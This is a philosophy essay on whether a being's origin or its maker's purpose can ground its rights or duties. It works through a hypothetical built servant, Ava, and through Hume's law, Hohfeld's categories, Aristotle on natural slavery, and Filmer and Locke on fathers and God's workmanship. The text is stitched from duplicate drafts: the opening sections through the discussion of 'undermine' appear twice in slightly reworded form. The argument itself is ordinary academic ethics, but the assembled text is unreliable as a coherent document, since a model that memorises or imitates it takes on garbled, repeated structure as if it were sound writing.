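# Whether rights can be inferred from origin or design, and what this means for the fact-value distinction

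## What the question asks

Some arguments in ethics go from a premise about how a being came to exist, or what its maker meant it to do, to a conclusion about its rights. Philosophers have long disputed these arguments because the premises look like plain facts and the conclusions are moral. For example, Ben builds a being called Ava to cook his meals and clean his house. Ava can think, talk and feel pain. When Ben tells her to clean the kitchen, she refuses. A neighbour concludes that Ava has no right to refuse, because Ben built her and built her to do this work.

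The neighbour's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Ben built Ava.
2. Ben built Ava so that she would serve him.
3. Therefore, Ava has no right to refuse to serve Ben.

Anyone with Ben's receipts and notebooks could check the premises without holding any moral opinion. The neighbour combines two kinds of argument. Premise 1 belongs to an origin argument, in which one infers rights, or their absence, from how a being came to exist. Premise 2 belongs to a purpose argument, in which one infers them from what a being exists to do.

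An argument is logically valid when its form alone guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion, whatever the non-logical words mean. The neighbour's argument fails this test. Replacing step 3 with "Ava has no freckles" keeps the same form, but the premises could be true and the new conclusion false. The philosopher Charles Pigden points out in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011) that "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife" has the same logical form as "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers". The inference about Fritz seems safe only because listeners already assume the definition of "bachelor". Adding that definition as a premise makes the argument valid.

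The neighbour needs an addition too:

2a. If someone builds a being to serve him, that being has no right to refuse to serve him.

With 2a added, the conclusion follows. A general moral premise like 2a, which links a descriptive fact to a normative conclusion (one about what someone ought to do, may do or has a right to), is a bridge premise. Someone who rejects the premise about bachelors by talking of a bachelor's wife has misunderstood a word, but someone can say "Ben built Ava to serve him, and she may refuse all the same" without misunderstanding anything. So 2a is a moral claim in its own right, and it could be false.

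Suppose Ben's parents had him so that someone would work the farm. If 2a applies to parents as well as builders, Ben has no right to leave the farm. If it applies only to builders, the neighbour has to explain why. Most philosophers accept that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect, a principle called supervenience. Ava and Ben differ in non-moral respects, so the principle does not refute the neighbour. But under it he has to name the difference that matters, and the claim that it matters is another moral premise.

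### Claims, liberties and moral status

A moral right, in the main sense, is a justified claim that others act or refrain in certain ways towards the holder, whatever the law says. Everyday talk of rights is looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) analyses rights using the elements identified by Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century. Two of these elements matter for Ava. A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages, for example, because her employer owes them to her. A has a liberty (Hohfeld's word was "privilege") to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. For example, a walker has a liberty to pick up a shell on the beach.

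"Ava has no right to refuse" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that she lacks the liberty to refuse, and so has a duty to serve. It can also mean that she lacks a claim, so Ben owes her no duty to accept her refusal and does not wrong her by forcing her. Neither entails the other. A man who has promised to help a friend move house has no liberty to stay in bed, but the friend may not drag him out. In Thomas Hobbes's imagined state of nature, where there is no government, each person has an unlimited liberty of self-defence but no claim against attack. Ava might have a duty to clean the kitchen and still have a claim against Ben locking her in it. Even if the neighbour shows that she has the duty, the neighbour needs a separate argument that Ben may use force.

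Moral status is also a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if and only if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Reasons that come from status bind every moral agent, while reasons that come from a relationship bind only the people in it. A father has one reason not to kill his child that he shares with every stranger, because of the child's status, and another because he is the child's father. Ava too might have claims against everyone because of what she is, and further claims against Ben alone because of what he did. Those further claims would not raise her moral status, so a being with no living maker would not have a lower status for lacking them.

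### Four inferences from making

Four inferences hide in the neighbour's remark and others like it:

- Origin gives the made being rights. Ben made Ava, so he owes her care.
- Origin denies the made being rights. Ava came out of a workshop, so she has none.
- Making gives the maker rights over the made being. Ben made Ava, so she is his.
- Purpose gives the made being duties. Ben made Ava to serve, so she ought to serve.

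A person can accept one of these inferences and reject the others. Parents commonly think they owe their children care because they brought them into the world, but don't think they own them. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) accept the inference from origin to rights and reject the one from origin to the absence of rights. They hold that an artificial mind's owing us its existence would not appreciably reduce our duties to it, and would probably add some, like those of a parent to a child or a god to a creature. Someone else might conclude that Ben owes Ava less because he made her. The fact that he made her cannot entail both conclusions unless it is itself contradictory, so at least one side is relying on a further premise. Probably both are, each using a different bridge premise to get from the fact to their conclusion.

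Some philosophers have tried to derive moral status itself from origin. Eva Kittay holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status. The usual objection is that this relationship gives reasons only to the people in it, while moral status should give reasons to any agent, even one from another planet. Andrew Brennan and Eric Katz propose that natural objects have status because nobody designed them for a purpose, and so deserve to be treated as ends and not as mere means. This does not imply that Ava, whom Ben did design for a purpose, has no status, since designed things may have it on some other ground, such as the capacity to feel pain.

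A maker's right is the supposed right of a maker over a thing because he made it. For centuries people have claimed that God has such a right to command his creatures. In Hohfeld's terms, a right to command is a power, an ability to change someone's duties. When a ship's captain orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, the midshipman gains a duty to scrub it. If Ben had this kind of power over Ava, it would not put her under any duty until he gave an order. If he has a plain claim to her service, she already has a duty to him by definition. But a duty to serve would not entail that Ben has a right over her. Ava's purpose might give her a duty to serve that she does not owe to Ben in particular, and it would not follow that he may sell her. Owning a thing also does not imply that the thing has duties, since Ben owns a toaster and it has no duties to anyone.

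"What Ava is for" has more than one meaning. It may refer to the purpose Ben had in mind, or to an etiological function, which is an effect whose past performance explains why a thing exists. Hearts, for example, are for pumping because earlier hearts pumped and their owners survived. In either sense, it is not obvious how a thing's purpose becomes its duty.

People easily confuse the question of whether Ben acted wrongly with the question of what duties Ava has. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), defends designing robots that want to serve human ends, against a consensus that this would be a new form of slavery. Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024), argues that designing artificial minds with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Even if Petersen is right and Ben did nothing wrong when he gave Ava a wish to serve, it remains open whether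 she must go on serving if she loses that wish.

### Facts, "ought" and the meaning of "good"

Critics reply that the neighbour has moved from a fact to a value. That reply draws on at least three distinct ideas. Dodd and Stern-Gillet (1995), in *The Is/Ought Gap, the Fact/Value Distinction and the Naturalistic Fallacy*, complain that long familiarity has blurred them. A later chapter on the same three ideas, *No-Ought-From-Is, the Naturalistic Fallacy, and the Fact/Value Distinction* (2018), is subtitled "The History of a Mistake".

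The fact-value distinction is the claim that statements of fact and statements of value differ in kind, for instance in what makes them true or whether they can be true at all. Some writers locate the difference in language. The doctoral thesis *Meta-ethical naturalism and the fact/value dichotomy* (2022), for example, argues against a supposed fundamental difference between descriptive and evaluative language. Hume's law is the claim that no set of purely descriptive premises logically entails a normative conclusion. It is named after David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century that moralists move from "is" to "ought" without explanation. In 1903, G. E. Moore used the term "naturalistic fallacy" for defining "good" as some other property, natural or metaphysical. Many people now use it for any step from "is" to "ought", which causes much of the confusion among these terms.

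It is possible to offend against each of these ideas and leave the other two alone.

The neighbour's daughter says that Ben was cruel to Ava, and holds that this is a statement of fact in the same sense as "Ben locked Ava in the cellar", true or false in the same way and open to the same kind of evidence. She therefore rejects the fact-value distinction, but she does so without deriving any claim from another or defining any moral word.

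The neighbour breaks Hume's law if he insists that "Ava ought to serve" follows logically from "Ben built Ava to serve". He may well still believe that moral truths differ in kind from truths about who built what, and he too has offered no definition.

A priest who says that "good" means "willed by God" would commit what Moore called the naturalistic fallacy, which covers metaphysical definitions too. He doesn't violate Hume's law, because he draws no conclusion about what Ava ought to do. He can also hold that facts and values differ in kind, if he thinks that God's will makes statements of value true while the state of the created world makes statements of fact true. A critic might answer that God's willing something would be one more fact, so this example is less clear than the other two. If the priest had said instead that "good" means "fit for its maker's purpose", he would have turned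 values into ordinary facts, and so given up the fact-value distinction as well as committing the naturalistic fallacy. These two errors are distinct, though they often occur together.

The priest's definition would let him argue from what God wills to what is good without breaking Hume's law. Pigden explains in *Naturalism* that a definition counts as an extra premise, so if "good" appears in the conclusion, it was already in the definition. But not every general statement about goodness is a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* notes that Moore separated the question "What is goodness?" from the question "What things are good?". Premise 2a resembles an answer to the second question. It identifies which beings lack a certain right without defining "right", so Moore's charge does not apply to it.

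Hume's law also has limits. Following J. L. Mackie, Dodd and Stern-Gillet exclude two kinds of case from it. The first is an "ought" that merely states the means to an end, as in "if Ben wants dinner at seven, he ought to shop by five". The second is an inference in which a rule of language already connects the premise to the conclusion. Logicians have also found trivial exceptions, so the law has to be stated more carefully.

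### What "undermined" can mean

The question is whether arguments like the neighbour's undermine the fact-value distinction, but "undermine" is ambiguous. In *Neo-Naturalism and its Pitfalls*, Cottingham (1983) calls deriving values from facts a fallacy that persists despite every attempt to eliminate it, but he also notes that his contemporaries commonly think the distinction has "broken down". These are opposite views of the same kind of argument, and a third is possible.

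On one reading, the arguer ignores the distinction and his inference fails, which violates the distinction without refuting it. On a second reading, the inference works, and its success refutes the distinction. On the third, the arguer relies on an unstated moral premise such as 2a. His argument may then be valid, but it does not challenge the distinction, because it derives a value from a fact and another value.

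A refutation would be the most interesting result and is the hardest to get. It would require a valid argument from premises that a person with no moral views could accept to a substantial moral conclusion. Such an argument would directly refute Hume's law. It would also refute non-cognitivism, the strong version of the fact-value distinction, on which moral judgements are disguised commands or exclamations and so neither true nor false. As Pigden observes, a judgement that cannot be true cannot be the conclusion of a valid argument, because a valid argument with true premises must have a true conclusion. The argument would also be a problem for a milder version, on which moral statements are true but something other than ordinary facts makes them true, since the ordinary facts would already guarantee their truth.

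Even if every such attempt fails, including the neighbour's, that is no evidence that facts and values differ in kind. A valid argument yields nothing of substance that its premises did not contain, whatever the subject. Pigden points out that nobody can validly draw a substantial conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them, yet nobody infers that statements about hedgehogs differ in kind from statements of fact. I think critics who cite Hume's law in support of the distinction tend to miss this.

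## What the question asks

Some ethical arguments start from how a being came to exist, or from what its maker meant it to do, and conclude something about its rights. Philosophers have long disputed these arguments because the starting points look like plain facts and the conclusions are moral. For example, Ben builds a being called Ava to cook his meals and clean his house. Ava can think, talk and feel pain. When Ben tells her to clean the kitchen, she refuses. A neighbour concludes that Ava has no right to refuse, since Ben built her and built her for this work.

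The neighbour's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Ben built Ava.
2. Ben built Ava so that she would serve him.
3. Therefore, Ava has no right to refuse to serve Ben.

Anyone with Ben's receipts and notebooks could check the premises without holding any moral opinion. The neighbour combines an origin argument, which bases rights or their absence on how a being came to exist (premise 1), with a purpose argument, which bases them on what a being exists to do (premise 2).

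An argument is logically valid when its form alone guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion, whatever its non-logical words mean. The neighbour's argument is not valid, because replacing step 3 with "Ava has no freckles" keeps the same form, yet the premises could be true and the new conclusion false. In *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), the philosopher Charles Pigden points out that "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife" has the same logical form as "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers". The inference about Fritz seems safe only because listeners supply the definition of "bachelor" themselves. Adding that definition as a premise makes the argument valid.

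The neighbour needs an addition too:

2a. If someone builds a being to serve him, that being has no right to refuse to serve him.

The conclusion follows once 2a is added. Premise 2a is a bridge premise, a general moral premise that links a descriptive fact to a normative conclusion (one about what someone ought to do, may do or has a right to). Someone who rejects the premise about bachelors and talks of a bachelor's wife has misunderstood a word, but a person can say "Ben built Ava to serve him, and she may refuse all the same" without misunderstanding anything. So 2a is a moral claim in its own right, and it could be false.

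Suppose Ben's parents had him so that someone would work the farm. If 2a covers conceiving someone as well as building someone, Ben has no right to leave the farm. If it covers only building, the neighbour has to explain why building matters and conceiving doesn't. Philosophers widely accept supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some non-moral respect. Ava and Ben do differ in non-moral respects, so the principle does not refute the neighbour. But under the principle he still has to say which difference matters morally, and his claim that it matters is another moral premise.

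### Claims, liberties and moral status

A moral right, in the main sense, is a justified claim that others act or refrain in certain ways towards the holder, regardless of the law. People often use the word "rights" more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) breaks rights down into elements, following Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century. Two of these elements matter most for Ava. A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee, for example, has a claim to her wages because her employer owes them to her. A has a liberty (Hohfeld's word was "privilege") to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. A walker, for example, has a liberty to pick up a shell on the beach.

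"Ava has no right to refuse" can therefore mean two things. If she lacks the liberty to refuse, she has a duty to serve. If she lacks a claim, Ben has no duty to her to accept her refusal, and he does not wrong her by forcing her. Neither entails the other. A man who has promised to help a friend move house has no liberty to stay in bed, but the friend may not drag him out. In Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where there is no government, each person has an unlimited liberty of self-defence but no claim against attack. Ava might likewise have a duty to clean the kitchen and still have a claim against Ben locking her in it. An argument that she has the duty would not show that Ben may use force, and the neighbour would need a separate argument for that.

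The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if and only if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Moral status gives reasons that bind every moral agent, while a relationship gives reasons that bind only the people in it. A father shares one reason not to kill his child with every stranger, because of the child's status, and has another because he is the child's father. Similarly, Ava might have claims against everyone because of what she is, and further claims against Ben alone because of what he did. Those further claims would not imply that she has a higher moral status than a being with no living maker.

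### Four inferences from making

The neighbour's remark, and others like it, can contain any of four inferences:

- Origin gives the made being rights. Ben made Ava, so he owes her care.
- Origin denies the made being rights. Ava came out of a workshop, so she has none.
- Making gives the maker rights over the made being. Ben made Ava, so she is his.
- Purpose gives the made being duties. Ben made Ava to serve, so she ought to serve.

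A person can accept one of these inferences and reject the rest. Parents commonly think they owe their children care because they brought them into the world, but don't think they own them. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) accept the inference from origin to rights but reject the inference from origin to a lack of rights. In their view, the fact that an artificial mind owes us its existence would not appreciably reduce our duties to it, and would probably add some, like those a parent has to a child. Someone else might conclude from the fact that Ben made Ava that he owes her less. That fact alone cannot entail both conclusions, so at least one side is relying on a bridge premise, and probably both are relying on different ones.

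Some philosophers have tried to derive moral status itself from origin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eva Kittay holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status. The main objection is that this relationship gives reasons only to the people in it, while moral status should give reasons to any agent. Andrew Brennan and Eric Katz, who write about the natural world, propose that a thing nobody designed for a purpose has moral status and should be treated as an end, not as a mere means. Their proposal does not imply that Ava, whom Ben did design for a purpose, lacks status, because designed things may have it on some other ground, such as the capacity to feel pain.

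A maker's right is the supposed right of a maker over a thing because he made it. For centuries people have asserted that God has a right to command his creatures. In Hohfeld's terms, a right to command is a power, which is an ability to change someone's duties. When a ship's captain orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, for example, the midshipman acquires a duty to scrub it. If Ben has a claim to Ava's service, then by definition she has a duty to him. But Ava could have a duty to serve without Ben having a claim to her service. Her purpose might give her a duty that she does not owe to Ben in particular, and it would not follow that Ben may sell her. Owning a thing also does not entail that it has duties, since Ben owns a toaster and it has no duties to anyone.

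"What Ava is for" can mean what Ben had in mind, or it can mean Ava's etiological function. A thing's etiological function is an effect whose past occurrence explains why the thing exists. Hearts, for example, are for pumping because earlier hearts pumped and their owners survived. Under either meaning, it is not obvious how a thing's purpose becomes its duty.

People can easily confuse the question of Ava's duties with the question of whether Ben acted wrongly. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), defends designing robots that want to serve human ends, against a consensus that this would be a new form of slavery. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing artificial minds with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Even if Petersen is right and Ben did nothing wrong when he gave Ava a wish to serve, it remains open whether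 she must keep serving once she no longer has that wish.

### Facts, "ought" and the meaning of "good"

Critics object that the neighbour has moved from a fact to a value. There are at least three distinct ideas behind this objection. In *The Is/Ought Gap, the Fact/Value Distinction and the Naturalistic Fallacy*, Dodd and Stern-Gillet (1995) complain that long familiarity has blurred the differences between them. A later chapter on the same three ideas, *No-Ought-From-Is, the Naturalistic Fallacy, and the Fact/Value Distinction* (2018), is subtitled "The History of a Mistake".

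The fact-value distinction is the claim that statements of fact and statements of value differ in kind, for instance in what makes them true or whether they can be true at all. Some writers describe this as a difference between descriptive and evaluative language. The doctoral thesis *Meta-ethical naturalism and the fact/value dichotomy* (2022) argues against a fundamental difference of this sort. Hume's law, named after David Hume, is the claim that no set of purely descriptive premises logically entails a normative conclusion. Hume complained in the eighteenth century that moralists move from "is" to "ought" without explanation. The naturalistic fallacy is G. E. Moore's 1903 name for defining "good" as some other property, natural or metaphysical, but many people now use the phrase for any step from "is" to "ought".

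It is possible to offend against each of these ideas and leave the other two alone.

The neighbour's daughter says that Ben was cruel to Ava. She holds that this is a statement of fact just as "Ben locked Ava in the cellar" is, true or false in the same way and open to the same kind of evidence. She rejects the fact-value distinction without inferring one claim from another or defining any moral word.

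The neighbour breaks Hume's law if he insists that "Ava ought to serve" follows logically from "Ben built Ava to serve". He may well believe that moral truths differ in kind from truths about who built what, and he too has offered no definition.

Suppose a priest says that "good" means "willed by God". Moore would accuse him of the naturalistic fallacy, since the charge extends to metaphysical definitions. The priest does not break Hume's law, because he draws no conclusion about what Ava ought to do. He can also keep a difference in kind between facts and values if he thinks that God's will makes statements of value true while the state of the created world makes statements of fact true. This example is less clear-cut than the other two, because a critic might object that God's willing something would be one more fact. If the priest had said instead that "good" means "fit for its maker's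 purpose", he would have turned values into ordinary facts and given up the fact-value distinction as well.

The priest does not break Hume's law when he uses his definition to argue from what God wills to what is good. As Pigden explains in *Naturalism*, a definition counts as an extra premise, so if "good" appears in the conclusion, it was already in the definition. But not every general statement about goodness is a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, Moore distinguished the question "What is goodness?" from the question "What things are good?". Premise 2a is closer to an answer to the second question, because it picks out beings that lack a certain right without defining "right". Moore's charge therefore does not apply to it.

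Dodd and Stern-Gillet, following J. L. Mackie, exclude two kinds of case from Hume's law. The first is an "ought" that merely states the means to an end, as in "if Ben wants dinner at seven, he ought to shop by five". The second is where a rule of language already ties the premise to the conclusion. Logicians have also found trivial exceptions, so the law has to be stated more carefully.

### What "undermined" can mean

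Do arguments like the neighbour's undermine the fact-value distinction? The word "undermine" is ambiguous. In *Neo-Naturalism and its Pitfalls*, Cottingham (1983) calls the derivation of values from facts a fallacy that nobody has managed to eliminate, but also notes that his contemporaries commonly think the distinction has "broken down". These are opposite verdicts on the same kind of argument, and a third is possible.

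On one reading, the arguer ignores the distinction and his inference fails, so the distinction still holds. On another, the inference works and so refutes the distinction. On the third, the arguer relies on an unstated moral premise such as 2a. His argument may then be valid, but it derives a value from a fact and another value, which leaves the distinction intact. Every argument from origin or purpose has to be checked against these three readings, whether it concerns Aristotle's slaves, Locke's God or an artificial mind.

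A refutation would be the most interesting result and is the hardest to get. It would require a valid argument from premises that a person with no moral views could accept to a substantial moral conclusion. Such an argument would directly refute Hume's law. It would also refute non-cognitivism, the strong version of the fact-value distinction, which holds that moral judgements are disguised commands or exclamations and so neither true nor false. As Pigden observes, a judgement that cannot be true cannot be the conclusion of a valid argument, because a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion. A milder version holds that moral statements are true but that something other than ordinary facts makes them true. It would also be in difficulty, since the ordinary facts would already guarantee their truth.

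If every such attempt fails, including the neighbour's, that is no evidence that facts and values differ in kind. Pigden points out that nobody can derive a conclusion about hedgehogs, by logic alone, from premises that never mention hedgehogs, yet nobody infers from this that statements about hedgehogs differ in kind from statements of fact. Critics who cite Hume's law in support of the fact-value distinction therefore need a different argument for it.

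The most likely refutation relies on functional kinds, such as watches or sea captains, whose members we identify partly by what they are for. A watch that loses an hour a day is a bad watch, and we don't seem to need a moral premise to conclude that. Perhaps "servant" is also a functional kind, and Ava is a bad servant. The neighbour would still have to show that she may not refuse, since a watch can be bad without breaking any duty.

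Telling a fallacy from a hidden premise takes more judgement. Any invalid argument becomes valid if a listener adds "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion", and if adding that premise counted, nobody would ever commit a fallacy. The added premise has to be general, and the arguer has to be willing to state it and apply it to cases he did not have in mind. Joanna Bryson states her premise more openly than most. *Robots Should Be Slaves* lists among its fundamental claims that it is right and natural for people to own robots, so a critic has to dispute that claim or its scope. Bryson also holds that servants are good and useful provided no one is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person, so her premises may not apply to a being like Ava.

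The neighbour's argument, as he first gave it, is invalid. If he accepts 2a for Ava and its counterpart for Ben on his father's farm, his morality is consistent, though rather grim, and our disagreement with him is about 2a.

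## Purposes and makers as sources of rights before Hume

Before Hume, philosophers inferred how others may treat a being from its purpose or from who made it. Aristotle argued from purposes in the fourth century BC. In seventeenth-century England, Robert Filmer argued from fatherhood that nobody is born free. John Locke replied that because God made everyone, no human being belongs to another.

### The human function

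Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, wants to know what the best human life consists in. People agree in calling it happiness, he says, but this is a platitude until someone explains what happiness is. He looks for the explanation in the function of a human being, meaning the activity characteristic of one. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well.
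2. Human beings have a function.
3. Their function is whatever activity is peculiar to them.
4. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, so only the activity of reason is peculiar to human beings.
5. To perform a function well is to perform it with the virtue, or excellence, that suits it.
6. Therefore, the human good is rational activity in accordance with virtue.

Aristotle adds that the activity has to fill a complete life, since one swallow does not make a summer.

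Aristotle supports premise 2 mainly by asking whether the carpenter and the tanner have functions but a human being has none, and whether the eye, the hand and the foot have functions but the whole person has none. But a carpenter has a function because he took up a trade, and a hand has one because of what it does for the body. A human being as such has no trade and is not obviously a part of anything. Aristotle could reply that by "function" he only means a characteristic way of living, which every kind of living thing has. That makes premise 2 fairly uncontroversial, but it makes premise 1 harder to accept. A man who plays the lyre well is a good lyre-player, but it doesn't follow that playing the lyre is good for him, since he may hate it. Similarly, someone could be an excellent example of a human being and still ask how that benefits him.

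Perhaps Aristotle never meant to persuade such a person. He says earlier in the same work that following lectures on what is noble and just requires a good upbringing. So he is not attempting the kind of argument that would refute Hume's law, though some of his twentieth-century followers hoped for one. His conclusion also concerns only how a person lives well, and implies nothing about what other people may do to him.

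### Slaves and animals

In Aristotle's *Politics*, purposes do settle what people may do to one another. He defines a slave as a living possession, an instrument that belongs wholly to its master. If shuttles could weave by themselves, he remarks, masters would have no need of slaves. He then asks whether nature intends anyone for this condition, and argues that it does:

1. Some people can follow reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves, and bodily work is the best they can do.
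2. Where one thing is fit to rule and another to obey, both benefit from the arrangement, as when the soul rules the body or people rule tame animals.
3. Therefore, these people are better off under a master.
4. Therefore, it is right for them to be slaves.

No people that anyone has enslaved fits the description in premise 1. Aristotle noticed part of the difficulty. He says that nature intends to give slaves and free people different bodies but often fails, and that nobody can see the difference between their souls. He also concedes that the critics of slavery are partly right, because capture in war can enslave someone who does not deserve it. Some Greeks thought that noble descent determined who was free. Aristotle answers that nature may intend good parents to have good children but cannot always bring it about. He therefore treats a person's descent as, at most, evidence of what that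 person is like.

Even if people like those in premise 1 existed, step 4 would not follow from step 3, because being better off under someone's direction is different from being his property. Aristotle's own view of children shows the difference. He says a father should rule his child because the child's power of deliberation is immature, but he insists that the child is ruled as a free person. To get from direction to ownership, Aristotle needs a bridge premise, such as "anyone who cannot deliberate, and who benefits from another's direction, may be owned". The need for this premise is easy to miss because he uses "slave by nature" both for a human being who belongs to someone else and for one with a certain kind of mind. A reader who agrees that some people have such minds may therefore think he has already agreed that they belong to someone else.

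Natural slavery also fits badly with the function argument. If rational activity is the function of human beings, a slave's good should also consist in it. Aristotle says it seems absurd to deny slaves virtue, since they are human and share in reason, but if they have virtue it is unclear how they differ from free people. He decides that a slave needs only enough virtue to keep him from failing at his work. He therefore judges slaves by their usefulness to someone else, rather than by the standard of human good he applies to free men.

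Aristotle reasons similarly about animals. Many animals provide food for their newborn young, such as milk. He infers that plants exist for the sake of animals, and animals for the sake of man, since nature makes nothing in vain. But a cow makes milk that feeds her calf, and nothing comparable connects the calf to the farmer, except that he finds it useful. Usefulness isn't enough to show purpose, because by that standard people would exist for the sake of the parasites that feed on them.

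Even if animals did exist for the sake of man, we would need a further premise to conclude that we may kill them. Aristotle draws this conclusion without one, and then extends the argument to people. He says that hunting is a natural way of acquiring things, and that we ought to practise it against wild beasts and against people whom nature intends for subjection but who "will not submit". He calls war of this kind naturally just. This is the neighbour's argument about Ava, applied to war. Aristotle treats the refusal to serve as a reason for force, but even a duty to serve would not be a reason for force.

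### Filmer and Locke on fathers

Sir Robert Filmer wanted to show that subjects owe their king obedience whether or not they agreed to it. In *Observations upon Aristotle's Politiques* (1652), he held that Adam was the father, king and lord of his family. He wrote that a son, a subject and a slave were at first the same thing, and that a father could sell his children. In the accompanying *Directions for Obedience*, he added that everyone becomes at birth the subject of the man who begets him. He thought that even God rules mankind by right of fatherhood.

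Filmer's *Patriarcha, or the Natural Power of Kings* (1680), published after his death, traces the authority of kings to this subjection of children. In his view, kings are the heirs of the first fathers, or their subjects should regard them as such. Filmer thought the law of nature binds a father to do his best to preserve his family, but he observed that no nation gives children a legal remedy against a father who governs them unjustly.

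In *Two Treatises of Government* (1690), Locke complains that Filmer never explains how begetting a child gives anyone absolute power over it. He therefore gives several answers to an argument he has heard from others, that fathers have power over their children's lives because they gave them life.

He first attacks the bridge premise, in a single sentence, by pointing out that a person who gives something does not always have a right to take it back. He then attacks the factual premise at much greater length, arguing that God, not the father, gives a child life. Making a living creature, in his view, means shaping its parts, fitting them to their uses and putting a living soul into them. A father cannot even list the parts of his child's body, or mend it when it goes wrong. Nobody could make anything so intricate without designing it, and most fathers, when they beget a child, think only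 of satisfying an appetite. Even those who want children merely provide the occasion for them, like Deucalion in the Greek myth, who threw stones over his head and saw them turn into people.

Finally, Locke supposes for the sake of argument that begetting does give dominion. The mother would then have at least an equal share, since she nourishes the child in her own body. So the father would still not be the absolute ruler Filmer claims he is.

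Most of Locke's argument doesn't refute the maker's right. He concedes that someone who could make a living creature "might indeed have some pretence to destroy his own workmanship", where "pretence" means a claim. He objects that fathers don't qualify as makers. Ben, who designed Ava's parts and can mend them, fits Locke's description of a maker better than any father does.

Locke also retells a story about men in Peru who had children with captive women in order to fatten the children and eat them. Some people defended a father's power by pointing out that fathers have often sold or abandoned their children. Locke replies that if custom proved a right, the men in the story had a right to eat theirs. The story, true or not, also counts against arguments from purpose, because the children were conceived to be eaten and still had no duty to allow it.

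But Locke does not reject purposes altogether. A little later he suggests that adultery and incest are sins mainly because they go against "the main intention of nature", the increase of mankind. For Locke, nature's intentions are God's, so he needs to explain why God's purposes for people bind them when a father's do not.

### The workmanship argument

His explanation comes in the second treatise. Locke describes a state of nature in which people have no common government. They are free and equal, but the law of nature forbids them to harm one another in life, health, liberty or possessions. He gives as a reason that human beings are the work of an all-powerful and infinitely wise maker, who sent them into the world on his business. "They are his property," he writes, "whose workmanship they are". Set out in steps, the argument is:

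1. God made all human beings.
2. Whoever makes a thing owns it.
3. Therefore, God owns all human beings.
4. Nobody may destroy what belongs to someone else without the owner's permission.
5. God has given nobody permission to destroy himself or another person.
6. Therefore, nobody may destroy himself or another person.

Step 5 needs a qualification, since Locke allows people to kill a murderer as punishment. With that qualification the argument is valid, and it contains two bridge premises. Almost anyone who believes in property will accept premise 4. Premise 2 is the maker's right, and the whole argument depends on it. Locke comes close to stating it in the words just quoted, so he does not slip from "is" to "ought" without noticing.

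God's ownership alone would not make people equal. A farmer who owns a dog and some sheep can set the dog over the sheep, and Locke grants that God could likewise put one person above another by a clear declaration of his will. Locke argues that without such a declaration we have no reason to suppose any ranking, because people have similar faculties and share one nature. Nobody can therefore assume that God made some people for the use of others. Locke does think that the lower animals exist for human use, so he agrees with Aristotle about cattle, but he uses the same kind of reasoning to deny that anyone is a slave by nature.

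A single origin can support both God's right over people and their freedom from one another. God has a maker's right over all people because he made them. Since people did not make one another, none of them has this right over anyone else.

However, this does not yet give people rights against each other. If a guest smashes Ben's toaster, he wrongs Ben, not the toaster. If people were simply God's property, a murderer would wrong God, and his victim would have no claim against him. Locke clearly wants the victim to have one, since he says that an injured person has a right to compensation which belongs to that person alone and which no magistrate can waive.

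The best way to fill this gap is to treat each person as the caretaker of his own life. Someone looking after a friend's bicycle may not destroy it, but he can demand that others leave it alone. Locke says that everyone has a duty to preserve himself and not "to quit his station wilfully", which rules out suicide. A person with such a duty plausibly also has a claim that others let him carry it out.

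Locke reasons in a similar way about food in the first of the *Two Treatises of Government*. He argues that God planted a strong desire for self-preservation in man, so man followed his maker's will when he acted on it and therefore had a right to use the creatures that would keep him alive. Locke also says that God planted strong sexual desires in men, but he does not infer a right to adultery. Since God implanted both desires, Locke needs something other than their origin to tell which desires show what God wants people to do.

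### If makers own what they make

An obvious problem with the principle that whoever makes a thing owns it is that people make things too. Locke thought that people could come to own unowned things by working on them. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), observes that ownership of whatever one has made seems to follow from Locke's theory of property. Locke therefore had to show that Filmer's view did not follow from his own principles.

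*A Critique of Nozick's Comments on Parental Obligations and Children's Rights* quotes a passage in which Nozick points out that, for Locke, God owns human beings, with all their exalted qualities, because he made them. Locke therefore could not use the easiest argument against parents owning their children, which is that no one can own a human being. He has to rely on the claim that parents do not make their children.

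That claim is weak. A father doesn't know how an embryo grows, but a farmer who plants an apple seed doesn't know how it becomes a tree either, and Locke would hardly deny that the farmer owns the apples. If making a thing requires fully understanding it, people make very little. If it requires only work and an intention, then parents who plan a child do make one, and Ben's parents, who wanted a farmhand, would own him.

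On the *Critique*'s reading of Nozick, the claim also prevents Locke from saying that parents owe their children care because they caused them to exist. The *Second Treatise of Government* gives another reason. Parents must preserve, feed and educate their children because the children are God's workmanship, which God has placed in their care. This explanation is coherent, but it gives atheist parents no reason to care for their children.

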